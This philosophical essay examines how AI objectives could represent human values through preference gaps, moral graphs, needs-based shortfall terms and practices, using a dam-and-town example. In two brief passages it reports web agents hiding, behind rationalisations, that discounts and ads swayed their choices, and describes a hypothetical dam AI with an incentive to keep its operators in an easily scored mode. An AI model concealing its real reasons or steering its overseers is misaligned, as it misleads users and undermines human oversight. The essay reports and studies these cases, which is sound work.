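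Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. It shows that she is not indifferent, because any improvement, however small, would break a tie. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this relation a preferential gap and trace it to values that people cannot always measure on one scale. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

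The daughter may have a complete ranking and just not know what it is. Her hesitation would look the same, so the argument alone cannot rule this out. It is less plausible if she would still hesitate after learning everything about both lives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experimental work, including a study by Cettolin and Riedl (2019), as evidence that real people's preferences are incomplete.

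Random noise in her choices does not explain the pattern either. Suppose she faced these choices many times and picked the boat half the time against either version of nursing, but picked nursing with the raise over nursing without it 99 times in 100. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, an even split between F and N means their utilities are equal, and 99 per cent for N+ over N means N+ is about 4.6 units higher. She should then pick N+ over the boat 99 times in 100, not half the time.

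### How far other formats repair this

The simplest repair is a partial order, which is transitive but can leave some pairs unranked. It puts N+ above N and leaves the boat unranked against both, which matches her view. But a bare list of such comparisons covering whole futures would be enormous and would give little guidance about new options. Utility functions are useful in practice because they are compact.

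A vector-valued utility is more compact. It scores each option on several scales, such as security and belonging. Suppose the boat scores (3, 8), nursing (8, 3) and nursing with the raise (8.1, 3), and that she prefers one option to another if it is at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. This gives the right answers so far, but it leaves too much unranked, because no raise could make nursing rank above the boat.

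A range of weights solves that problem. Suppose security counts for between 40 and 60 per cent of the total, belonging makes up the rest, and she prefers an option only if it wins at every weight in the range. With security at 40 and then 60 per cent, the boat scores 6 and 5, and nursing with the small raise scores 5.04 and 6.06, so she prefers neither. If a larger raise lifted nursing's security score to 12, nursing would score 6.6 and 8.4 and beat the boat at every weight. The objective is now a family of utility functions, and somebody has to choose the scales and the range.

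Interval-valued utilities give each option a lowest and a highest value. One natural rule is that she prefers X to Y only if X's lowest value is above Y's highest. This can handle the raise if the boat has a wide interval and the nursing jobs have narrow ones. It fails if a small improvement to the boat, such as new nets (F+), doesn't settle the matter either. She prefers F+ to F and N+ to N, but does not prefer F+ to N or N+ to F, so the intervals would have to satisfy

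high(F) < low(F+) ≤ high(N) < low(N+) ≤ high(F)

which would make high(F) smaller than itself. A different rule, under which both ends of X's interval must be above those of Y's, avoids the contradiction. The intervals then work just like a vector with two scales.

So an objective can encode a gap, provided it is not a single utility function. Some philosophers think it shouldn't, because gaps seem to leave people open to exploitation. Suppose the daughter has accepted N+, and someone talks her into swapping it for the boat, and later the boat for N. She has never swapped for something she ranks lower than what she had, but she has lost the raise for nothing. Gustafsson (2022) argues for completeness from cases like this. Thornley (2023) replies that she is safe as long as she never accepts anything she ranks below an option she has already turned down. She turned down N+ when she took the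 boat, so she would refuse N. This rule seems acceptable to me, although it makes her present choice depend on past offers.

Filling the gaps creates its own problem, because a careers adviser with a complete ranking could steer thousands of undecided people towards the same job before they had formed a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see a use for gaps in an AI system's own preferences. If the system at the dam adds up its rewards across different modes of operation, it has an incentive to keep its operators in whichever mode is easiest to score well in. It would lack that incentive if it ranked outcomes only within a given schedule of modes and never compared one schedule with another. They admit it is unclear how to engineer such preferences at scale.

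### What thick models add

Even a perfect record of the daughter's gaps would not explain why she has them. Edelman and colleagues, who include Zhi-Xuan and Franklin, therefore want a representation that does more than order options. It should separate values from other influences on choice, such as social pressure, and carry over to new situations. It should also cover values people hold together. For example, if schools compete on test scores, parents and voters end up arguing about scores and never state their shared aim of educating well-rounded citizens.

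Many developers now write values as text in the "constitutions" and specifications that guide language models. Unlike rankings, text can state reasons, but it doesn't limit what counts as a value or specify how values fit together. Suppose a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A model told to be helpful could supply them, refuse, or explain the underlying ideas. If it chooses badly, its developers cannot easily tell whether it misread "helpful", "safe" or the relation between them. Adding "but be safe" might then make it refuse all medical advice. Klingefjord (2024), in the talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, makes a similar complaint about words like "freedom", which mean different things to different people and leave unclear when they apply.

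A thick model limits what can count as a value, much as a grammar limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. It might require that a value be part of living well and not just a means to something else, that it come from a real practice, or that it improve on a value someone held before.

The comparison is a little unfair to preferences and text. Their failures are well known partly because people use them, whereas Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical. The best-developed thick model is also text, although in a fixed format.

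### Values as policies of attention

That example comes from Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend will check that it is open and quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something she cherishes.

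They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice, where paying attention to them is itself part of living well. They record each value on a card with a title and a short list of these things. "Honesty" becomes several cards because people who value it attend to different things. One person attends to the limits of her evidence, another to how a listener might misread her, and a third to whether her words match what she feels. All three would say they value honesty, but they would give a friend different advice.

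### The moral graph experiment

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this on 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded the trial, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the 6 January rioters had used.

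A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed the participant about what the answer should take into account. If the participant offered a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made and what they had attended to at the time. The researchers report that 97 per cent of participants arrived at a card.

GPT-4 also wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Participants read three of these and said whether the person had become wiser, meaning that someone who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one in that context, because the new one clarifies what mattered about it or balances it with other concerns. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method devised for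 ranking web pages, in which votes for one value also help any value judged wiser than it.

Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value was placed fairly in the graph. The paper's appendix treats the second figure as agreement that the winning value was wiser than participants' own, but a person can find a result fair without agreeing with it. The process also scored higher than two comparison runs of 300 people each on pol.is, a platform where participants vote on each other's statements. Some of that difference may be because participants spent a quarter of an hour with an attentive interviewer.

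Other results are weaker. The researchers tested whether the process brings out expertise by looking at 60 conversations with participants who had had or considered an abortion. The most common value among them, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more judgements came in, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted votes instead. This is encouraging, but it concerns one value that came up in about 13 conversations. The researchers also tested whether cards apply to new situations by asking participants which cards suited their chosen question. Participants picked cards written for that question 38.2 per cent of the time and cards written for the other questions 38.3 per cent of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the cards generalise, but the same result would be expected if the cards were too general to distinguish between an abortion and a homework dispute.

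The biggest problem is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. The researchers acknowledge this risk and note that the results may not hold in other cultures.

They did not train a model on the graph, but they suggest ways to do it. One is to generate an answer for each value and rank the answers by the values' positions in the graph, which gives pairs of the form "this answer over that one". A developer could still inspect the reasons and trace an answer back to the people behind it, but the training itself would use a ranking.

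A stated value may not govern what a system does. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested four web-browsing agents with 14 tasks on replicas of shopping, travel and housing websites. The agents' instructions expressed a general value, a specific preference or neither. Both values and preferences steered the outcomes, and agents given either made more use of filters and other site features. But discounts and advertisements often overrode these values and preferences, and the agents then gave rationalisations that hid this. The values were simple prompts, not moral graphs, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a system's stated reasons are the reasons for its choice.

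### When a different reason changes the best option

A preferentist can say that if reasons end up as a ranking of answers, they matter to an objective only when they change which option is best. Suppose two people rank every possible history the same way for different reasons. A system acting for them would do the same thing in both cases, and neither person could complain about the result. Edelman and colleagues come close to granting this when they make the practical objection that utility functions have no place for justifications without "impractically large state spaces".

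The reply seems weaker when a new option appears, such as an offer to buy the farm. Suppose two farmers below the dam rank the three schedules the same way, but one cares only about income and the other only about keeping his farm in the family.

| Option | Yearly income, in thousands | Chance that the farm stays in the family |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigation | 40 | 90% |
| Even release | 30 | 70% |
| Spring flood | 20 | 40% |
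| Sale | 100 | 0% |

Both men have the same ranking in the first three rows, so no number of further choices among the schedules would tell them apart. But the sale is the best option for the first man and the worst for the second. A learner that had explained the rankings by income would wrongly predict that the second man favors the sale, and would sell his farm.

The preferentist can answer that the two men never had the same preferences, because they agreed only about three options and a ranking of whole histories would always have included the sale. This is a good answer to whether preferences can encode the difference between the men, but a learner that has observed only three options still needs the reasons, or a substitute for them, to infer how each man ranks the fourth. The Deep Value Benchmark tests language models on a similar problem.

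A preferentist could use features to represent such values, scoring options on income, family continuity and so on, and learning a weight for each. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much in favour of this approach but raise two difficulties. A weighted sum assumes that people can always trade their values off against each other. Many evaluative concepts are also not features that a program can measure directly. Judging whether an action is helpful, for example, requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. They would instead model a decision in three stages: the person evaluates the options under each concept, combines the evaluations as far as she can, and then acts on a ranking that may still be incomplete. Language models may already have learned rough versions of many of these concepts from human text.

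If the second farmer had never thought about selling before the offer, he may have had no ranking of it to discover. The preferentist can say that he was disposed to refuse, and that this disposition counts as a preference. But he was disposed to refuse because of what he cares about, so an account of his preferences that covers unfamiliar options will have to mention his reasons.

Reasons are also useful for more than predicting choices. When one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, the rankings show only that they disagree. If the first group cares about finding the truth and the second about human dignity, each can examine the other's argument, and they may find a rule that serves both. Edelman and colleagues also point to the rejection of slavery, which in a record of rankings looks like any other change of taste. To call it progress, we have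 to judge the reasons for it. A preferentist can encode the rankings from before and after the change, but needs a standard outside both to say which is better, as with idealised preferences.

The view that values are reasons is therefore strongest on learning and on assessing preferences. It is weaker on encoding, because its best point there is about gaps, which other formats can also represent.

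### Standards fitted to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should meet normative standards that fit their roles, not that they should optimise people's reasons instead of their preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should be a good assistant.

Such an assistant would not assume that it knows what a person values, or that her preferences in one setting carry over to another. It would help the fisher's daughter understand both careers and take no position on which is better. It would let her values change without manipulating them, and it would refuse to harm other people on her behalf. It would still have to learn her preferences, but satisfying them would be only part of its task.

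Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that current training already works somewhat like this. Raters who compare a chatbot's answers are usually judging how helpful, truthful or harmless the answers are, rather than which one they would most like to receive. Their choices are evidence about a standard, much as a wine judge's scores are evidence about a wine's quality.

Someone still has to decide what the standards are. The proposal is that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate them, or that developers should use the standards those people would agree to. This seems to bring preferences back in, since people negotiate for what they want. How far it does so depends on what makes an agreement fair. If it is enough that everyone gains compared with a fair starting point, the standards still rest largely on preferences over outcomes, because people's preferences determine what counts as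 a gain. If standards must instead be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject, a preference is not enough by itself, because a person can want something without having a reasonable objection to going without it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards the second condition but leave the question open.

That choice matters most for those who cannot negotiate, such as the infants in the town. They depend on someone else to bargain for them under a test of mutual gain. Under a test of reasonable rejection, their need for safe water could be grounds for rejecting a schedule even if nobody at the meeting about the dam had asked for it.

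## The view that needs count whether or not they are wanted

Someone who rejects a schedule on the infants' behalf appeals to what would happen to them without safe water, and her case doesn't depend on whether they want it. Several philosophers hold that such facts are reasons for action in their own right. An objective built on their view would base some of its numbers on what harms people rather than on how people rank things.

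The view that needs count whether or not they are wanted is plausible only for some needs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, terrorists need bomb-making equipment, but nobody has a reason to supply it. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, therefore separates goal needs from welfare needs. A smoker has a goal need for a match because he aims to light a cigarette. People have a welfare need for a friend or a toothbrush because these help bring their lives up to a certain minimum quality. Colton points out that we have never thought of many of the things we need.

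### Needs and unavoidable harm

In "Necessity and Desire" (1984), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a need has more moral force than a desire only if the person will be harmed when it goes unmet and cannot escape the harm by choosing to want something else. A collector's need for one more stamp to complete a set fails this test, because he could give up collecting. A sick person's need for medicine passes, because it does not depend on any desire. An addict's need for a drug also passes, even though it depends on a desire, because he cannot get rid of that desire.

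David Wiggins's "Claims of Need" (1987), among the most influential accounts of need, gives moral weight only to what Wiggins calls vital needs. A need is vital if the harm from going without is bad, if the need is "entrenched", meaning that it would persist even if circumstances changed, and if almost nothing else could replace the thing needed. The infants' need for safe water meets all three conditions. The farmer's need for irrigation probably does not, because he could plant a different crop or accept compensation. Wiggins later defended the importance of the idea of need for moral, political and environmental philosophy in *An Idea we Cannot do Without* (2005).

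Wiggins also tried to make "must have" precise. Roughly, I need something if I have it in every realistic future in which I escape harm. Colton objects that this definition leaves out too many needs. Someone stranded in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt needs a campfire, warm clothes and a dune buggy to drive out, yet any one of them would save her, so she could survive without the other two. Colton instead compares her future with the campfire to her future without it. She needs the campfire if her life would go worse without it, in a way that leaves her further below a satisfactory level. An AI system could in principle estimate this, since it only has to predict how she would fare in each case.

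### Why needing is not a kind of wanting

Whether people want something depends on how they think of it. Suppose a feverish man wants the antibiotic his doctor described, which is the pill in the green packet. He may still not want the pill in the green packet, because he may believe it is rat poison. But if he needs the antibiotic, he needs the pill in the green packet, whatever he believes about it. Replacing one description of the pill with another can make a true statement about what he wants false, but not a true statement about what he needs.

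Needs do not depend on a person's goals either. Pölzler (2021), in *Basic needs in normative contexts*, gives the example of a person on hunger strike, who still needs food although eating is not one of his goals. According to Pölzler, most theorists go further and hold that basic needs do not depend on any kind of mental state. A person can need education even if neither she nor most people in her culture think she does.

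A choice is therefore evidence about the options as the chooser saw them. If the feverish man leaves the green packet on the table, a learner that represents the options as "antibiotic" and "no antibiotic" will infer that he prefers to stay ill.

### What choices show when people have stopped wanting

Suppose a woman in the town has drunk from a pond all her life. The water gives her stomach pains, which she regards as part of getting old. The council installs a free tap next to the pond, but she still uses the pond 19 days out of 20. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, a learner would infer that the pond is better for her by about 2.9 units of utility, the natural logarithm of 19. This may describe her preferences accurately, but it has the wrong sign as an estimate of what is good for her, and another year of observations would only make the learner more certain of it.

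If a woman does not know that dirty water causes her pains, a defender of preferences can appeal to what she would want if informed. That appeal helps less if she does know and has stopped minding, because long deprivation can lower people's hopes as well as limit their knowledge. A system that allocated clean water according to inferred preferences would send it to her neighbours, who have had clean water before and complain when they lose it.

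Edelman and colleagues describe something similar in social media. A person whose friendships have faded may spend his evenings scrolling, and a preference model will represent him as someone who simply wants to scroll. The philosopher David Braybrooke included companionship in his 1987 list of basic needs, so on his account this person lacks something he needs, even if he is content to scroll.

### What choices show about infants

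The learner has plenty of misleading evidence about the woman at the pond, but it may have no evidence about an infant. Suppose it initially gives equal probability to safe water being one unit better for the infant and one unit worse. She never chooses between water supplies, so both probabilities stay at 50 per cent, and the expected difference is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If the system then adds up everyone's expected utilities, the infant has no effect on which schedule it chooses, even though she has the same weight as everyone else.

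Engineers could give the learner a better starting assumption, for example that safe water is very probably good for babies. They would be right to do so, but the assumption would come from medicine, not from anything the baby did.

Babies make some choices, but relying on them could be worse than having no choices to learn from. If a dehydrated baby spits out a salty rehydration drink and accepts a sugary one, a learner that treats her like an adult will conclude that the sugary one is better for her. Her parents' choices are more useful, but they show what her parents want for her. A learner with no other evidence would infer that a baby with careless parents needs less.

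### Capabilities

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed an approach that measures how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, rather than starting from preferences or needs. A "functioning" is something a person does or achieves, such as being adequately nourished, and a "capability" is the option to do or achieve it. A man who fasts and a man who starves may eat equally little, but only the first has the capability of being well nourished. Data on what each man ate would not show this difference.

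Much international development policy in the 1970s and early 1980s focused on needs, until capabilities replaced them. Sen thought the needs approach was too narrow, and he and other critics also said it paid too much attention to commodities and too little to choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the complaint about commodities unfair to the approach's main defenders, who counted things like employment as needs. It also points out that capabilities as such have less moral force than needs, since being able to buy a sports car is a capability too. Sen responded by singling out basic capabilities, and Nussbaum listed ten that she considered essential to a dignified life, which is much the same task as listing needs.

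Measuring capabilities alone does not solve the problem of the woman at the pond. The free tap gives her the capability of drinking safe water, so the measure would count her as well supplied while she stayed ill. Capability theorists therefore measure functionings as well. For infants, only functionings matter, because an infant cannot act on an option.

### How a need enters an objective

Let n be the amount of something a person requires and x the amount she gets. Her shortfall is

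s = max(0, n − x)/n

If a woman needs 2,000 kilocalories a day and gets 1,500, her shortfall s is 500/2,000 = 0.25. With no food, s would be 1. At 2,000 kilocalories it is 0, and it stays at 0 if she gets 3,000, so extra food for her cannot make up for somebody else's hunger. This fits the view that only an unmet need gives others a reason to act. For example, everyone needs sleep, but nobody has a reason to offer a bed to a man who has just slept well.

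Dividing by n removes the units, so an objective can combine food with water, but it does not make equal shortfalls equally serious. An infant who gets three quarters of the water she needs and a child who gets three quarters of the schooling he needs both have a shortfall of 0.25. An engineer who wants the objective to treat the infant's shortfall as more serious has to add weights.

The choice of x also matters. If a town needs 20 litres of water per person each day and gets 30 for half the year and 10 for the other half, its average is 20 and its yearly shortfall is zero, even though everyone has only half the water they need for six months. It would also be a mistake to measure the river's flow instead of the water people have, since a tanker could meet the same need. Theorists therefore distinguish needs, such as safe water, from their "satisfiers", such as the river or the tanker.

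### A term in a sum, a threshold and a constraint

Suppose each person in the town needs 20 litres of safe water a day, and the three dam schedules have the following effects. Each schedule's score is the farmer's income minus w times the shortfall, where w is the weight given to the need.

| Schedule | Farm income, in thousands | Safe water in the driest month, litres per head per day | Shortfall | Score if w = 20 | Score if w = 50 |
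|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigation | 40 | 12 | 0.40 | 32 | 20 |
| Even release | 30 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Spring flood | 20 | 17 | 0.15 | 17 | 12.5 |

If the need is one term in a sum, other terms can outweigh it. The objective selects irrigation when w is below 25 and even release when w is above 25, so whoever sets w decides how much farm income justifies a given water shortage.

An engineer could instead treat the need as a threshold that the system must meet first. The system would choose the schedule with the smallest shortfall and use income only to break ties. The even-release schedule would then win however much money the others brought in. A hard constraint, which picks the most profitable schedule among those with no shortfall, gives the same result here because only the even-release schedule has none.

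The threshold and the constraint give different results in a drought. Suppose the shortfalls rise to 0.60, 0.20 and 0.35. Even release still ranks first under the threshold, because its shortfall of 0.20 is the smallest. The constraint excludes all three schedules, but the dam's gates still have to be set to some position. Engineers would have to write a fallback rule in advance, which would then be the real objective during a drought.

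A threshold can also require too much, which theorists call the "black hole" problem. If leaving every field dry would reduce the shortfall from 0.20 to 0.19, an objective that puts the need first would favor doing so. The sum with w = 50 would not, because the smaller shortfall would add half a point and the dry fields would subtract 30. Pölzler illustrates the problem with a state that spends millions on meeting one patient's need when the money could greatly improve many other people's lives. He concludes that in many contexts needs should have only weak priority, which other goals can sometimes outweigh. A term with a large weight gives needs that kind of priority.

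The constraint handles risk worst. Colton points out that people need protection even from dangers that may not materialise, such as a bomb with a 70 per cent chance of going off. A sum can count a one-in-ten chance of a 0.40 shortfall as 0.04. But a constraint that forbids any chance of a shortage would exclude every schedule, because no schedule can guarantee rain. The engineer has to permit some probability of a shortage, perhaps one in a hundred, and choosing it involves the kind of trade-off the constraint was supposed to avoid.

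### When needs compete with each other

Suppose the town and a village downstream each need 60 units of water, but the river can supply only 100. A constraint that both must have enough cannot be satisfied. If the town's threshold takes priority, the town gets 60 units and the village gets 40. The village would get nothing if the river carried only 60.

Adding up the two shortfalls does not settle how to divide the water. If the town gets 60 and the village 40, the total is 0 + 20/60, or about 0.33. If each gets 50, the total is 10/60 + 10/60, which is also about 0.33. Squaring the shortfalls before adding them favors the equal division, because it gives large shortfalls disproportionately more weight. The totals are then about 0.11 for the unequal division and 0.06 for the equal one.

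The philosopher Roger Crisp has defended a similar idea, under which help counts for more the needier the recipient is. A well-known drawback is that relieving enough people's headaches can outweigh one person's kidney transplant. Squaring the shortfalls does not prevent this, because one household short by 60 per cent contributes 0.36 to the total, while 37 households each short by 10 per cent contribute 0.37. Crisp would set trivial needs aside until the system has dealt with serious ones, but he admits that the key question is where to draw the line. A designer could also try to leave everyone short by the same fraction, but that has its own difficulties.

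### Where the numbers come from

The sum in the table is a utility function. The threshold can be one too when there are only a few options, and so can a constraint if every forbidden schedule gets the lowest possible score. The needs view can therefore use the same format, with numbers from a different source. The value of n can come from a doctor and x from a water meter, so neither depends on anyone's ranking.

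The weight w is harder to derive from facts about harm. Those facts can show that going without water is worse for an infant than going without a holiday, but they don't determine how much farm income should outweigh a given risk of illness. If the designers set w by what people are willing to give up for clean water, the objective depends on preferences again, and the weight for the woman at the pond would be zero because she would give up nothing.

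A system whose designers cite a theory of needs may not use facts about harm. In *ValuePilot*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) draw on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a theory of basic values to design an AI system that makes decisions for individual users. Maslow's hierarchy describes what motivates people, whereas Pölzler notes that needs in the moral sense are relations between a being and its environment.

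The system scores actions on six dimensions: curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness. GPT-4 wrote household scenarios with possible actions and scored them, and four reviewers removed the implausible ones, which left 11,938 scenarios and 100,255 actions. A network trained on these data came within 0.2 of the recorded score, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 66.7 per cent of cases. The best language model in the comparison did so in 51.6 per cent. Because GPT-4 produced the scores, these results measure agreement with GPT-4's judgement as much as insight into human values.

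The researchers then asked 40 people to rate how important each dimension was to them and to respond to 11 scenarios. They report that their system matched people's choices of action better than several language models did, including GPT-5. This comparison tests how well the system predicts choices, which is its purpose, but not whether anyone's needs were met.

The self-ratings also carry adapted preferences into the objective. Before using a rating p, the system replaces it with 1/(1 + exp(−10(p − 0.5))), which pushes high ratings up and low ratings down. Someone who has lived with danger for so long that she rates security at 0.2 gets a weight of about 0.05 for it, while her rating of 0.9 for curiosity becomes 0.98. Security falls from about 22% of the weight of curiosity to about 5%. A version based on needs would replace her ratings with a measure of how unsafe she is, and researchers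 would have to test it by how people fare.

### Paternalism

Critics of needs-based policy worry that officials will decide what people need and override what they want. The philosopher James Griffin imagines a group of scholars who must choose between a library extension and exercise equipment. They arguably need the exercise and only want the extension, but they want the extension more, and it would be odd to insist on the equipment.

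The example works against anyone who accepts strict priority and a generous list of needs. Braybrooke's list includes exercise. It works less well against Wiggins, because scholars without a gym can go for a walk, so the equipment is easy to replace. A weighted sum could favour the library too.

How paternalistic an objective is depends partly on how it measures x. If x is the amount of safe water the woman at the pond drinks, a system can improve its score by fencing off the pond. If x is the amount available to her, fencing off the pond doesn't improve the score once the tap is working. The second measure leaves her free to keep drinking from the pond, which keeps her ill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives choice less weight in such cases, and says there is no reason to leave a polluted well open just so that villagers can choose between clean and unclean water.

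None of this is much of an objection to meeting the needs of infants, who have no considered judgement to override. If a mother gives her baby pond water, the baby suffers from her choice. Liberals generally accept that harm to others can justify coercion, though *Needs, harms, and liberalism* (McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, 2025) addresses a "scope problem" for that principle. The more things count as harm, the more reasons there are to interfere.

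Needs theorists can also give people a say in what counts as a need. Braybrooke, and Len Doyal and Ian Gough in their 1991 theory, would include those in need among the people who decide. This is a sensible safeguard for adults, but someone who has adapted to deprivation may still judge their needs by low expectations.

### Disputed lists

Theorists disagree about what people need. Braybrooke asks what a person requires to be a citizen, parent, householder and worker, and his list includes sexual activity and recreation. Doyal and Gough recognise two basic needs, physical health and autonomy, and derive from them about eleven specific needs, such as protective housing and security in childhood. David Miller defines needs as what people require for a minimally decent life in their particular society, so literacy is a need in a technologically advanced society but not everywhere.

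In *A Theory of Human Need*, an essay on Doyal and Gough's book of the same name, Soper describes a dilemma. A theory that keeps to very general goals will offend few people but won't help anyone make policy, while one that specifies exactly what everybody must have invites the charge of imposing one culture's way of life on others. It helps to separate needs from satisfiers, the particular things that meet them. People in the Arctic and people in malarial regions can agree that they need protection from their surroundings, even though they require different things for it. But somebody still has to choose the satisfiers before an engineer can fill in n.

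Ordinary usage will not settle whether needs count when they are not wanted. *Broad, subjective, relative* lists 13 features that theorists have widely discussed as parts of the concept of basic needs, none of which had unanimous support. When members of the public rated such features, the everyday concept that emerged was broad, subjective and relative. This is awkward for theorists who define needs as objective and universal but also claim to describe what everyone means by the word.

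Even when an item is on every list of needs, theorists disagree about how much of it people need. Colton thinks that people need whatever brings their lives closer to going well, while others think they need only enough for a minimally decent life. If 20 litres of water a day is enough for a decent life and 50 for a good one, a household with 20 has a shortfall of 0.6 on Colton's standard and 0 on the other. The disagreement matters less in the worst cases. A household with no safe water has a shortfall of 1 on both standards, so a designer can act on severe deprivation without settling the dispute.

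### Whether needs matter only because informed people want them met

A preferentist could accept all these measurements and still hold that a need matters only because people would want it met if they were informed and thinking clearly. On this view, a system can use facts about harm to infer idealised preferences.

A hunger striker may know what starvation will do to him and still refuse food after calm reflection. If needing food were the same as wanting it when informed, he would not need it, but he plainly does. A preferentist can reply that the striker's informed refusal still decides whether doctors should feed him, and many people would agree. But the refusal can have that authority without determining whether food is good for him. A hunger strike is a sacrifice because going without food is bad for the striker, and it would not be one if his refusal made food stop mattering to his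 welfare.

Infants raise a further difficulty, because extrapolating their preferences, like extrapolating a squirrel's, means adding concerns they do not yet have. The obvious reason to add concern for an infant's health, rather than indifference to it, is that illness is bad for her. If that is the reason, her need for health explains the idealised preference.

The political theorist Brian Barry made a different objection in 1965. He argued that a person always needs something for some end, so all the interesting questions are about the end. Wiggins replies that in the serious cases the end is part of what "need" means. It makes sense to ask what Mary needs a hat for, but not what a baby needs a clean nappy for. Even if Barry is right, the end in the infants' case is avoiding serious illness, which is not a preference. His argument would show that we could do without the word "need", but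 it would not make the infants' claim depend on what anyone wants.

It may still seem mysterious how a fact about litres of water could give anyone a reason to act. Pölzler treats this as a real challenge for theories of need, which have to fit such reasons into the natural world. Preferentists face the same challenge, though, because they have to explain why the fact that the farmer ranks irrigation first gives a dam operator a reason to release water.

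## The view that some goods lie in acting, not in outcomes

A tanker can meet the infants' need for safe water as well as the river can. But the fishers' interest lies in the act of fishing, so the AI system would not satisfy it by closing the river and sending each household more fish than it used to catch.

The fishers may also enjoy their mornings on the river and need the income. A pleasant hobby could replace the enjoyment, and a pension could replace the income. If they would still complain after getting both, their complaint would be about losing the fishing itself.

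Notes by Meaning Labs suggest that people tend to leave such interests out when they give goals to machines. The goal is usually a step towards something they want to do themselves, and they mention only the step. In the notes' example, a man wants coffee while he finishes a piece of writing, and looks forward to the camaraderie that will follow. A system given only the stated goal would make as much coffee as possible, as quickly as possible.

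### Making, doing and practices

The distinction goes back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which separates making from doing. Making aims at a product distinct from the activity, as shipbuilding aims at a ship, while in doing, acting well is itself the end. Someone who spends an evening with a friend, for example, is not making a product. Aristotle also held that living well consists in using one's capacities for reason and for life with others, so nobody could simply be given a good life.

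In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre distinguished two kinds of goods that people get from a practice, his term for a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. External goods, such as money and prestige, are also available in other ways, while internal goods are available only to people who take part. In his example, an adult rewards a child with sweets for playing chess and for winning. As long as the sweets are the child's only reason to play, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. Once he cares about the skill and imagination that chess demands, cheating defeats his own purpose.

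MacIntyre later compared two fishing crews. One exists only to supply a market as profitably as possible, and its owners should invest elsewhere if fishing stops paying. Members of the other may have joined for the wages but have become devoted to fishing well and to their shared way of life. The AI system's deliveries could replace everything the first crew provides, but not what the second crew's members value.

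Some interests that lie in acting do not belong to a practice. An old man who insists on buttoning his own shirt has an interest in doing it himself, although buttoning has no community and hardly any standards of excellence.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would think you were writing a great novel while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, partly because they want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them.

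People's reluctance to plug into Nozick's experience machine may be weaker evidence than he thought. When Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along, many of them preferred to stay. Some of people's reluctance to plug in may therefore come from attachment to the life they already have.

Even a firm refusal to enter Nozick's experience machine would show only that experiences are not all that matters. Preferentists already agree, since a fisher can prefer real fishing to a perfect imitation. Nozick's less famous "result machine" is closer to the case at the dam. It produces in the real world whatever result you would have produced yourself, so you would have real fish without having fished for them.

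A preferentist can rank a history with the result machine below one without it, so the two views differ mainly about what grounds the interest in fishing. Suppose the deliveries continue for ten years and a fisher stops missing the river. If her interest in fishing rested on her preference, she no longer has a complaint. On MacIntyre's view, she has lost goods that she can no longer recognise, much as the woman at the pond has stopped noticing what the water does to her. His view doesn't imply that anyone should force her to fish again, since a person who fishes under orders gets few of the internal goods of fishing.

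### Practices in writing on AI alignment

The philosopher John Tasioulas objects to an AI ethics built on maximising the fulfilment of preferences. His *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* proposes an alternative that recognises many values and stresses procedures as well as results. Peli Grietzer goes further in The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*. He argues that rational people have no final goals and instead fit their actions to practices, which are self-developing networks of actions, dispositions, standards and resources.

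Grietzer starts by asking what thinking and choosing contribute to a good life. If they are good only in themselves, they become a kind of ritual, which doesn't fit cases like gymnasts practising flips to get better at flips. If they are good only for what they bring about, the good itself becomes hard to find. When friends speak heart to heart, for example, it is unclear what further thing the friendship would be for. Grietzer answers that an action can belong to a good practice as a note belongs to a melody. He sums this up as "promote x x-ingly". For example, a mathematician promotes good mathematics by doing good mathematics.

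Grietzer's main evidence is the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics, in which the best work belongs to a larger story and leads to more good work of many kinds. Grietzer concludes that qualities such as elegance and strength support each other because they are parts of one thing worth caring about. But Tao's account also seems compatible with the view that the larger story is valuable only as a means to elegant proofs and strong theorems, so it illustrates Grietzer's view more than it proves it.

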